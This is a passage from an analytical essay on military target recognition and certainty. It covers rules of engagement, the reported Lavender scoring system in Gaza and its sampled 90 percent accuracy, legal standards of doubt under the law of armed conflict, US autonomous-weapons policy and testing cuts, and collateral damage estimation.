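Rules of engagement (ROE) base permission to fire on the label. Under "weapons tight", permission requires the label "hostile", which in the example depends on the 90 percent threshold. The officer who approves the ROE may never have seen the loss table that produces this threshold. Under "weapons free", only an identification as friendly rules out firing, so the boundary of "hostile" does not matter. With the invented losses, a helicopter that is 85 percent likely to be civilian and 15 percent likely to be an enemy is labeled "unknown", and "weapons free" alone would not prevent a unit from firing at it.

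The label still does not give permission to attack. Under "weapons hold", even a contact labelled "hostile" normally may not be attacked. Pilots' radio vocabulary also separates identification from permission. *Multi-service tactical brevity code* defines "bandit" as an aircraft positively identified as an enemy under the theatre's criteria, and adds that the word doesn't imply "direction or authority to engage". A US Navy training text, *Appendix A Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, ties "hostile" more closely to the theatre's rules of engagement, defining it as a contact positively identified as an enemy in accordance with those rules.

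According to *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), identifying a contact as friend, neutral or hostile normally leads to a preprogrammed response, while "unknown" leaves a high-risk decision open. If so, a crew will think hardest about the contacts without a firm label and may act almost automatically on a "hostile" label based on a computed probability of 91 percent.

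Outsiders can't check how often that happens. The published papers explain the formulas and the layout of the tables, but they don't give the loss values, the priors or the number of trials behind the likelihoods that any force uses. Catalogues list both the 2009 edition of STANAG 4162 and the 2005 edition of STANAG 1241 as superseded, so details may have changed. Bodenmüller writes that he could not publish significant results without disclosing restricted information. He reports that the identifications matched what military operators expected, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they were correct, because operators can expect the wrong thing, as the F-15 pilots did when they shot down the Black Hawks in 1994.

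## Lavender in Gaza: a sampled accuracy figure and a standing approval

According to officers who used it, the Israeli military software Lavender scored people rather than sensor images, rating how likely each resident of Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Journalists reported both a specific accuracy figure for Lavender and the general permission that followed from it, which is rare for a military recognition system. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny important parts of the journalists' account.

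### What the officers described

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It reports that the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The software gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, and a high score made a person a potential target.

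About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army had used Lavender as an auxiliary tool until then, but after the check it gave sweeping approval to use the system's lists. Officers say they had to treat its output more or less as an order and were not required to examine the intelligence behind it.

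At its peak, the software marked about 37,000 people. The number changed as the army raised or lowered the required score. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

Officers still checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day. The standing approval settled only who was a target, because a strike also depended on an estimate of civilian harm, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out.

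### The IDF's account, and what others have added

In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander then decides on each strike individually. Under these rules, tools like Lavender can never be the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are".

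The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both accounts could be true if officers ignored the rules or their superiors waived them. But the two sides disagree about whether the software predicts who is a militant, and the evidence on that point favours the officers. Abraham quotes a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of an Israeli military AI centre, who described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. A later newspaper investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, also says Lavender gives a percentage score for membership of a militant group. It adds that reports to senior leaders did not show how analysts or software had arrived at the intelligence.

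The 90 percent figure and the approval are less well supported. The Guardian also published them, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted. Ynet then repeated the Guardian's report, so the three reports don't independently confirm each other. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

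In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous witnesses. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or what they had done, and that only people select and approve strikes. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reports that the IDF also objects that the interviews deal mainly with early intelligence work and reveal little about how commanders approve strikes. The Guardian answers that some witnesses took part in final approvals, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents. The objection about early intelligence work seems weaker against the 90 percent figure, since checking a list of suspects is that kind of work.

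### How much a few hundred checks can show

If the figure is correct as reported, it is the share of marked people who really were what Lavender indicated. That makes it a posterior probability, so it already reflects how rare militants are in the population. If 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were not members, Lavender wrongly marked only about 0.16 percent of Gaza's other residents. A test report giving this misidentification rate would have looked excellent, even though one in ten people on the list was there by mistake.

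Abraham doesn't give the exact size of the sample, but it makes little difference:

| People in sample | Found wrong | 95 percent interval for the share wrong | Wrong among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 6.2 to 15.0% | 2,300 to 5,600 |
| 300 | 30 | 6.8 to 14.0% | 2,500 to 5,200 |
| 500 | 50 | 7.5 to 13.0% | 2,800 to 4,800 |

The last column assumes that the error rate in the sample held for the entire list. It counts everyone marked, though the army did not attack all of them. Even so, an error rate that sounds tolerable for one decision means thousands of wrongly marked people over 37,000 decisions. One officer told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically". A larger sample would have narrowed the range of the estimate, but the same people would still have been wrongly marked.

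### Which people the errors concerned

The officers said Lavender had wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said most of the mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else.

A single figure of 90 percent hides such a pattern. Imagine a sample of 300 people, 240 of whom had used the same phone for years, while the other 60 had phones that recently changed hands. If 6 of the 240 and 24 of the 60 were wrong, the error rates would be 2.5 and 40 percent, and the pooled rate would be exactly 10 percent. An order that required a proper check whenever a phone had changed hands would slow down work on a fifth of the list and deal with four-fifths of the errors. (These numbers are invented, and the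 army might not have known which phones had changed hands.)

The voice check could detect a militant's wife using his old phone, but not his brother or adult son.

Conditions also changed after the sample was taken. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, recommends software of this kind without naming Lavender, and gives changing phones every few months and changing address often as examples of suspicious signs. As the war went on, huge numbers of civilians had to leave their homes, and one officer said that people in Gaza changed phones "all the time". If Lavender used those signs, the war would have raised the scores of ordinary people, and a sample from the second week would not show the increase. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded more broadly that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on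 faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Lowering the threshold after the check

An accuracy figure for a list belongs to the threshold at which the testers drew their sample. People with lower scores look less like known militants, so if the scores mean anything, a larger share of them will be civilians. An invented example shows the size of the effect:

| Score | People | Members | Share right in this band | Share right in this band and above |
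|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 95% |
| 80 to 89 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 85% | 90% |
| 70 to 79 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 60 to 69 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 67.5% |

Suppose the army samples its list with the threshold at 80 and finds 90 percent accuracy, and that lowering the threshold to 70 reduces accuracy over the whole list to 80 percent. B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it had run out of targets. On such a day, every new target would come from the 70 to 79 band, where only 60 percent are members. Officers who rely on the 90 percent figure would then be wrong about these targets four times as often as they believe.

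The real drop could be smaller or much larger, since nobody has published Lavender's accuracy by score. The staff may also have drawn their sample at a low threshold, in which case the list would have been more than 90 percent accurate whenever the army raised the threshold. Either way, the figure stays valid only if somebody takes a new sample after each change in the threshold. A few hundred manual checks is a small job for an army planning thousands of strikes.

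The required score changed, and the army also sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, according to B., who said the software then marked civil defence workers and police officers. He thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, because they didn't really endanger soldiers.

### What the checkers could know

The 90 percent is the rate at which the checkers' judgment agreed with Lavender's output, because the staff had only other intelligence to compare it with. On a test range, by contrast, engineers know which vehicles are tanks because they parked them there. B. said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and "didn't know who the junior operatives were". Most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior, so the checkers probably had little intelligence to check those cases against.

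The checkers may also have repeated the software's errors. If both relied on the same phone records, and those records still listed a militant as the owner of a phone his brother now used, both would mistake the brother for the militant, and the check would count this as a correct identification. A checker could also have found no evidence against a real militant and counted him as a mistake, which would make Lavender look less accurate than it was.

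It is also unclear which standard the checkers used. Abraham writes in one place that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10 percent were not members of its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. If 270 of 300 people in a sample are affiliated with Hamas, but 30 of the 270 work for the police or civil defence, the software is 90 percent accurate by the first standard and 80 percent by the second. A sample cannot determine which of these people an army may lawfully attack, because that is a legal question.

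The training data had the same ambiguity. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe a method called positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and measures how closely everybody else resembles them. It has no group of confirmed civilians, so the training data alone can't show how often it mistakes a civilian for a militant. One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the supposed militants in its data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on that data will tend to flag civilians with similar communication habits. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would not have counted those cases as errors.

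### Whether any figure could justify a standing approval

Even a correct 90 percent leaves open whether an army should stop checking individuals because of it. By the threshold rule from the howitzer example, a 90 percent probability is enough only if killing a civilian by mistake is less than nine times as bad as killing a militant is useful. In the invented 70 to 79 band, the limit is one and a half times. Whoever lowers the threshold therefore also lowers the value placed on a civilian's life, perhaps without noticing. (The rule ignores family members, who may die even when the target is correct.)

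One officer defended the short checks by saying that only a senior commander was worth an analyst's time. With a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The army did have few analysts and a long list of suspects, but the less a strike achieves, the surer an army should be before carrying it out, because a mistake does just as much harm. If there is no time to check a junior suspect, the army loses relatively little by leaving him alone.

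The shortage of time also depends on how long a useful check takes. At half an hour per person, a hundred analysts working ten hours a day could check 37,000 names in under three weeks. That is slow for an army under pressure to produce targets every day, but possible, and the analysts could have started with the recently transferred phones.

B.'s better argument for the statistical approach was that he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". People make mistakes too, especially when they are angry or grieving, and nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender. If those analysts were wrong 20 percent of the time, Lavender would have made fewer mistakes for any given number of targets.

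The number of targets grew, however. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the list held only a few dozen senior operatives. A list of 50 with 20 percent errors contains 10 wrong names, while a list of 37,000 with 10 percent errors contains 3,700. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article in +972, argues that greater precision in single strikes can make far more strikes possible. He also calls the war a genocide made possible by AI, a claim that an accuracy figure can neither support nor refute. His narrower point about scale is sound, because an error rate doesn't measure how many times an army will use the permission.

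The IDF and its critics largely agree that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning recommendation. *Gaza*, a September 2024 release from Human Rights Watch, states this principle, and the IDF says its rules forbid such decisions at any level of accuracy. By that standard, even 99 percent accuracy would not have justified the approval that the officers describe. The IDF and its critics mainly dispute whether analysts really examined each person.

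The share of Lavender's recommendations that analysts rejected would help to settle whether they examined everyone independently. If they did, and Lavender was right 90 percent of the time, they should have rejected roughly one name in ten. i24NEWS reports that, as of December 2026, the IDF has not said how often officers overrode recommendations from its AI tools.

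## The certainty required by the law of armed conflict and by US weapons policy

Even if everyone agreed that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the people it marked, they would have no percentage in any treaty to compare that with. The law of armed conflict sets a standard of certainty for each attack, and US policy sets another for each autonomous weapon. Neither standard gives a number, so two officers can read the same test report and disagree about whether the results are good enough.

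### The duty to verify a target

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the target is a military objective. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers this duty customary law, which binds all states.

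In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) describes how the drafters rejected a stricter proposal that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military. Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference settled on "everything feasible". Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, including the danger to the attacker's own troops and competing demands on reconnaissance aircraft. Compliance therefore depends on the commander's effort. Hitting a mobile crane after doing everything feasible doesn't break this rule, but skipping an easy check does, even if the target turns out to be a howitzer.

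Sari divides verification into four steps. The attacker gathers information, judges how reliable it is, decides whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the first three steps. A recognizer's error rates belong in the second step. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions. A commander who could easily have learned a recognizer's error rates but never asked for them has arguably left the second step incomplete.

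### How much doubt the law allows

Two other articles apply when doubt remains after checking. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy isn't using them for military action.

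The wording of Article 52 fits recognizers awkwardly. It seems written for an attacker who knows that a building is a school but is unsure who is inside, whereas a recognizer typically misjudges what the object is. Lawyers tend to apply the rule anyway. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, treats misidentification by an autonomous weapon as a possible problem under both articles.

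Some doubt nearly always remains in war, so a great deal depends on how much of it is too much. Sari collects the answers that governments, courts and commentators have given:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the protocol | Even "slight doubt" requires the attacker to seek more information |
| France, Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is military |
| Norway | More likely than not |
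| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit only of "substantial doubt" |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith; "mere speculation" is not enough |
| Israel's Supreme Court, on civilians suspected of taking part in hostilities | Well-based information, with a "heavy" burden on the army |

Only Norway's standard converts directly into a number, which is anything above 50 percent. The howitzer recognizer's declarations would meet it in three of the four cells, including the village at short range, where 41 of every 100 objects declared howitzers are civilian vehicles. The threshold for "reasonable certainty" is much harder to identify. Declarations on open ground are right 89 percent of the time at short range and 68 percent at long range, but a French or Spanish officer would find no figure in the manuals to compare with these rates. Experts who have written their own manuals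 also declined to set a threshold, and the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations calls the required level of doubt "unsettled".

### The American wording

US forces also require "reasonable certainty" for positive identification (PID), and NATO's targeting doctrine has nearly the same definition. Sari, however, regards such requirements as policies that help soldiers follow the law, not as evidence of how much certainty the law requires. If he is right, a US commander could loosen PID for one operation, down to whatever the legal minimum is, without any change in the law.

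The Pentagon sets out its view of that minimum in the Law of War Manual, and it changed that view in July 2023. The earlier edition stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status in doubtful cases. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This moved the United States closer to the position of countries that have ratified the protocol. Sari still cites the July 2023 edition, so the change apparently stands.

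Under the revision, a crew that sees a vehicle and knows nothing else about it must presume that it is not a military objective and hold fire. The presumption ends when the information "indicates" a military objective, and a recognizer's declaration is information. The word "indicates" does not distinguish a declaration that is right 89 percent of the time from one that is right 30 percent of the time.

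### Should the threshold move with the stakes?

In a 2019 article on uncertainty in targeting, Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued that the law sets no single threshold of certainty. In their view, the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. Sari agrees and calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived.

The threshold rule from the howitzer example, *C* / (*C* + *B*), is one way to make this idea exact. Suppose an object may be a missile launcher about to fire on a city, and destroying a launcher would do ten times as much good as a mistaken attack would do harm. The required probability is then only 9 percent, so an army that followed the rule could lawfully attack objects that looked like launchers even if about nine in ten of them were not.

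Results like this are a reason to want a firmer minimum, a level of justified belief below which an attacker may not deliberately strike a person or object, however valuable the target would be. People usually associate this position with Adil Haque, a law professor who wrote *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) and *Law and Morality at War* (2017). Sari also cites both works among those that share the intuition behind a variable threshold. The two ideas are compatible, since a threshold can rise with the stakes and still have a minimum.

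With a floor at 50 percent, the two approaches give different answers only when the attacker gives more weight to a right engagement than to a wrong one. If he weighs a wrong engagement four times as heavily as a right one, the formula already requires 80 percent certainty and the floor has no effect. If he weighs it a quarter as heavily, the formula allows the howitzer recognizer everywhere, but the floor rules it out in the village at long range, where a declaration is right 30 percent of the time.

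Another weakness of variable thresholds is that they can count military value twice in favour of an attack. The rule on proportionality already forbids attacks whose expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive relative to the military value, and a variable threshold then lets the same value lower the certainty an attacker needs. Defenders of variable thresholds can answer that proportionality covers harm around a lawful target, so the risk that the target itself is a civilian has to be weighed separately.

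A minimum level of certainty is hardest to defend when the suspected launcher is 40 percent likely to be real. If the attacker holds fire, a great many civilians in the city may die, and they have as strong a claim to protection as the driver of a truck that looks like a launcher. But attackers themselves estimate how valuable their targets are, often under pressure and with incomplete intelligence. A minimum that doesn't depend on that estimate guards against commanders who persuade themselves that every target is vital. That seems a good reason to have one, although it would be a reliable safeguard only if everybody knew roughly where it was set.

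### When an autonomous weapon verifies its target

It is also unclear when an attacker using an autonomous weapon must verify targets. According to the ICRC, whoever activates the weapon must assess at that point whether every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

Sari argues that nobody can fully verify the target when the weapon is activated, because the duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit, and there is no such object yet. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the thing in front of the sensor an hour later will be a launcher or a lorry. Part of the duty therefore remains after launch, and either the weapon or a person has to perform it. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves this work for humans. However, if people could feasibly check a target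 and would do it more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to do so, other things being equal.

The ICRC also holds that machines can't make legal determinations. Sari replies that if so, and if verification can't be complete when the weapon is activated, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments don't.

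How much this matters depends on the weapon. The Israeli Harpy, one of Sari's two examples, circles over an area and dives on radars whose signals match a library of enemy air defences. The signal it detects is what makes the object a target. His other example, the SPICE-250, is a guided bomb that compares camera images with learned features of a target type. Those features are only a proxy for what makes the object a lawful target, and as the tests on radar images showed, a recognizer may even have learned features of the ground around the vehicle. Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends far more on the recognizer's error rates for the SPICE-250 than for the Harpy.

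In the ICRC's view, those rates and the limits on where the weapon may go are most of the evidence that the person activating it will have. In Sari's view, they help show whether the machine is fit to complete the verification. Under either view, someone has to compare the weapon with the alternatives. Whether the law requires a human check depends mainly on how often people and software mistake trucks for tanks, which the Project Maven figures don't include.

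### Can an error rate verify one particular target?

In his article, Trumbull imagines a drone that identifies enemy armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but mistakes one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles. He proposes that commanders fly it at night, keep it at least 500 feet from schools, and use a smaller warhead in towns.

None of these measures lowers the 10 percent misidentification rate. Flying at night makes a mistake less terrible because children are unlikely to be on the bus, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object. Staying away from schools reduces the number of buses the drone encounters. A smaller warhead protects bystanders when the drone correctly identifies an armoured vehicle. If the testers worked in daylight, flying at night also changes the operating conditions, and the rate could be well above 10 percent.

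The drone's declarations can still be much more reliable where there are fewer buses. They are right 99 percent of the time where there is one school bus for every ten armoured vehicles, but just under half the time where there are ten buses for every armoured vehicle, which is too low to meet even Norway's standard. The tested error rates are the same in both places, so an attacker can't use them alone to show that it has met the legal standard.

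Adding the base rate doesn't fully solve the problem, because international courts look for evidence about the specific target. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, argued that the character of the zones under attack made the attacks lawful. The appeals chamber rejected this and required a case-by-case distinction between civilian and military targets. Suppose a valley contains nine howitzers for each civilian vehicle. Any vehicle there has a 90 percent chance of being a howitzer before any sensor data is collected, which is above the 80 percent threshold from the worked example. The arithmetic would therefore allow the commander to fire at all of them, even though nobody has verified, as the law requires, that any particular one is a military target.

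Statistics have a place in verification. A recognizer's declaration is evidence about a particular object because the sensor examined that object, and the error rate shows how strong that evidence is. Reports from a pilot or an informant also have error rates, but hardly anyone measures them. But a posterior probability combines what the sensor detected with what was generally true of the area, and a careful commander would want to know how much each contributed.

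A high accuracy figure doesn't remove the separate duty of effort. Suppose a recognizer is right 95 percent of the time under the present conditions, and a second pass would take a minute and have no other drawback. The 95 percent may settle the question of doubt, but Article 57 still requires the second pass. Ordering crews to stop checking because a test went well can therefore violate Article 57 even if the test result is correct. The officers' account of Lavender, if true, raises this problem as much as the question of whether 90 percent was enough.

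### "Sufficient confidence" in a weapon

The US standard for weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires testing, training and doctrine that together give "sufficient confidence" in three things: that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy; that it will complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator; and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. The directive sets no error rate or confidence level for any of these.

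The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt, so a recognizer that points out objects to a gunner can enter service without this review, even if the gunner nearly always follows its suggestion. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of the policy added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through them.

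The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101*, a manual dated 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operationally testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and takes part of its authority from Directive 3000.09. In an operational test, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions. Testers report on whether it is effective, suitable for its users, survivable and, if it is a weapon, lethal. A recognizer's error rates bear mainly on effectiveness. An overall verdict of "effective" can hide a high error rate under particular conditions, as the 3 percent requirement did in the howitzer example, unless the report also gives the rates for each condition.

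The people applying each standard may rely on the other standard to address a weapon's weaknesses. Pentagon reviewers may accept a weapon with a known weakness because they expect commanders to apply the law in each attack. Commanders may then trust the weapon because it passed the review. If the weakness is recorded only in an annex that nobody sends to the field, neither group has dealt with it.

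### Revisions and staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

Both documents are likely to change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes it, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could put US and allied troops at risk and asked how the Pentagon would limit that risk if the new version compressed testing. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators are also working on legislation. The test manual may change too, since the Pentagon planned,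 as of March 2026, to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of the year, according to GAO.

Meanwhile, the office behind the test manual has lost most of its staff. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) gives Congress and the Pentagon an independent view of whether new weapons work. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the number later rose to 45.

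GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, breaks the posts down by field:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Including the front office, the first column totals 89 posts. The other 37 may have been in units that the reorganization abolished. Land warfare, which probably covers many of the weapons that must distinguish tanks from trucks, lost the largest share and has recovered the least.

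The list of programs the office oversees shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before the cuts, but GAO's table shows it as the number afterwards. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. The bigger concern for new software is that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route to the field as of February 2026. Its staff told GAO that they now handle more programs, some in fields they don't know well, which makes it more likely that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. Officers can't account for a shortfall in their orders if testers haven't recorded it. GAO described this as a risk and didn't identify a weapon that had reached troops with such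 a shortfall.

Hegseth defended the wider policy in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delivering a weapon two years late can also lead to deaths, and some testing is surely redundant. But if the extra risk comes from using a recognizer in conditions where it hasn't been tested, much of that risk may fall on civilians, who gain little from faster delivery.

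GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines ten Pentagon AI projects, including automatic target recognition. Officials answered its survey in the summer of 2025. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their system in operations and four had not. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

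The last answer matters most for error rates, because only someone who keeps counting errors will notice when a tested rate is out of date. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other seven officials did expect monitoring. Some projects were also at an early stage and may not have had monitoring plans yet. GAO cautioned that ten selected cases can't represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects.

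The division meant to help projects follow the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by late October.

### Words or numbers?

There are good reasons to keep percentages out of the law on attacks. If Schmitt, Schauss and Sari are right, any single figure would be too strict for some attacks and too lax for others. Officers usually combine a recognizer's output with radio intercepts, the vehicle's behaviour and reports from other units, and they have no sound way to convert this evidence into a percentage. A required figure would encourage them to invent one, or to adjust the assumed base rate until the result met the requirement. It could also lead crews to stop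 looking once they reached it. A crew that reaches 90 percent in ten seconds might skip a check that would have shown a family in the vehicle.

Vague wording also has drawbacks. When a single attack goes wrong, the attacker can nearly always describe the belief behind it as reasonable, and often it was. A pattern of errors appears only when someone counts wrong decisions over many attacks and compares the count with an expected rate. A weapon that holds fire when in doubt also needs a programmed cut-off, which someone has to choose even if the law doesn't set one. NATO's identification software already has such a cut-off in its loss table.

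The case for a numerical threshold is stronger when approving a weapon than when deciding on an attack. Reviewers have months, the testers know what each object was, and neither group is under fire. Unless reviewers define "sufficient" before the test, they can call almost any result sufficient afterwards. They could, for example, require a misidentification rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, in every condition for which they approve the weapon. That would take about 300 error-free trials in each condition. It would also rule out the howitzer recognizer on open ground at short range, where it made 2 errors in 400 trials, even though that was the only condition in which it was worth using at a cost ratio of 4 to 1.

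## Collateral damage estimation: approval that rises with estimated risk

US forces already use numbers to decide who may approve an attack, but these numbers measure the danger to bystanders rather than the chance that the target is the wrong one. Before a planned strike, an analyst estimates how much harm it would do to civilians nearby. A higher estimate leads to tighter restrictions on the weapon or moves the decision to a more senior commander, in some cases the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out this graded authorization step by step.

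### The five levels

The analyst looks up a distance called the collateral effects radius and marks the area within that distance of the target. If the area contains nothing civilian or otherwise protected, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If it does, the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, which assumes a more restricted attack with a smaller radius. For guided weapons, the levels work like this:

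| Level | Question | Restriction if the estimate is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within reach of any conventional US weapon? | Almost none |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within reach of any guided weapon? | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | Is anything civilian within reach of this particular warhead? | This warhead or one with a smaller radius, sometimes with a delayed fuse |
| 4 | Would the blast damage civilian buildings if the warhead exploded underground or inside the target? | As level 3, normally with a delayed fuse |
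| 5 | How many civilians would the attack kill or injure? | As analysed so far, sometimes only by day or only at night |

Some targets always need a level 5 estimate, such as a power station that serves both an army and a town.

A joint technical group calculates the radii from weapon tests, combat observations and computer models. At the first three levels, a person standing unprotected beyond the radius has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the limit is 1 percent structural damage to buildings, because the method assumes at that level that civilians are indoors. The radii also allow for misses. If 90 percent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aiming point, and the target's coordinates are accurate to within 8 metres 90 percent of the time, the combined allowance is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. The group then rounds the radii up.

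Each restriction has a drawback. A delayed fuse, for example, holds off the explosion until the warhead is buried, which protects people nearby but may also spare the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore describe the method as balancing risks to civilians, the mission and the force's own troops.

At level 5 the analyst estimates casualties for each building or outdoor area:

casualties = thousands of square feet affected × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

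The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings close to the explosion, and 0.25 for buildings only in the outer half of the radius. In an invented example, 6,000 square feet of an apartment block lie in the outer half, with 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 5 at night. The estimate is 6 × 2 × 0.25 = 3 casualties by day and 7.5 at night, which the analyst rounds up to 8.

### The casualty cut-off value

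Until 2018, the next step was to compare this estimate with the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, a number in the rules of engagement. With a cut-off of 10, the commander could bomb the target near the apartment block at any hour. With a cut-off of 5, the estimate was still "low", but the strike carried the restriction "Day attack only". With a cut-off of zero, the estimate was "high" at any hour, and the strike needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power. So rules of engagement can contain a number and still be usable. The number only determined who had to decide, and was not a legal limit on civilian deaths.

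Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, traces the cut-off to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. Peter Gersten, then an Air Force major, recalls that a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. Commanders then wanted a figure agreed in advance. The figure was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration.

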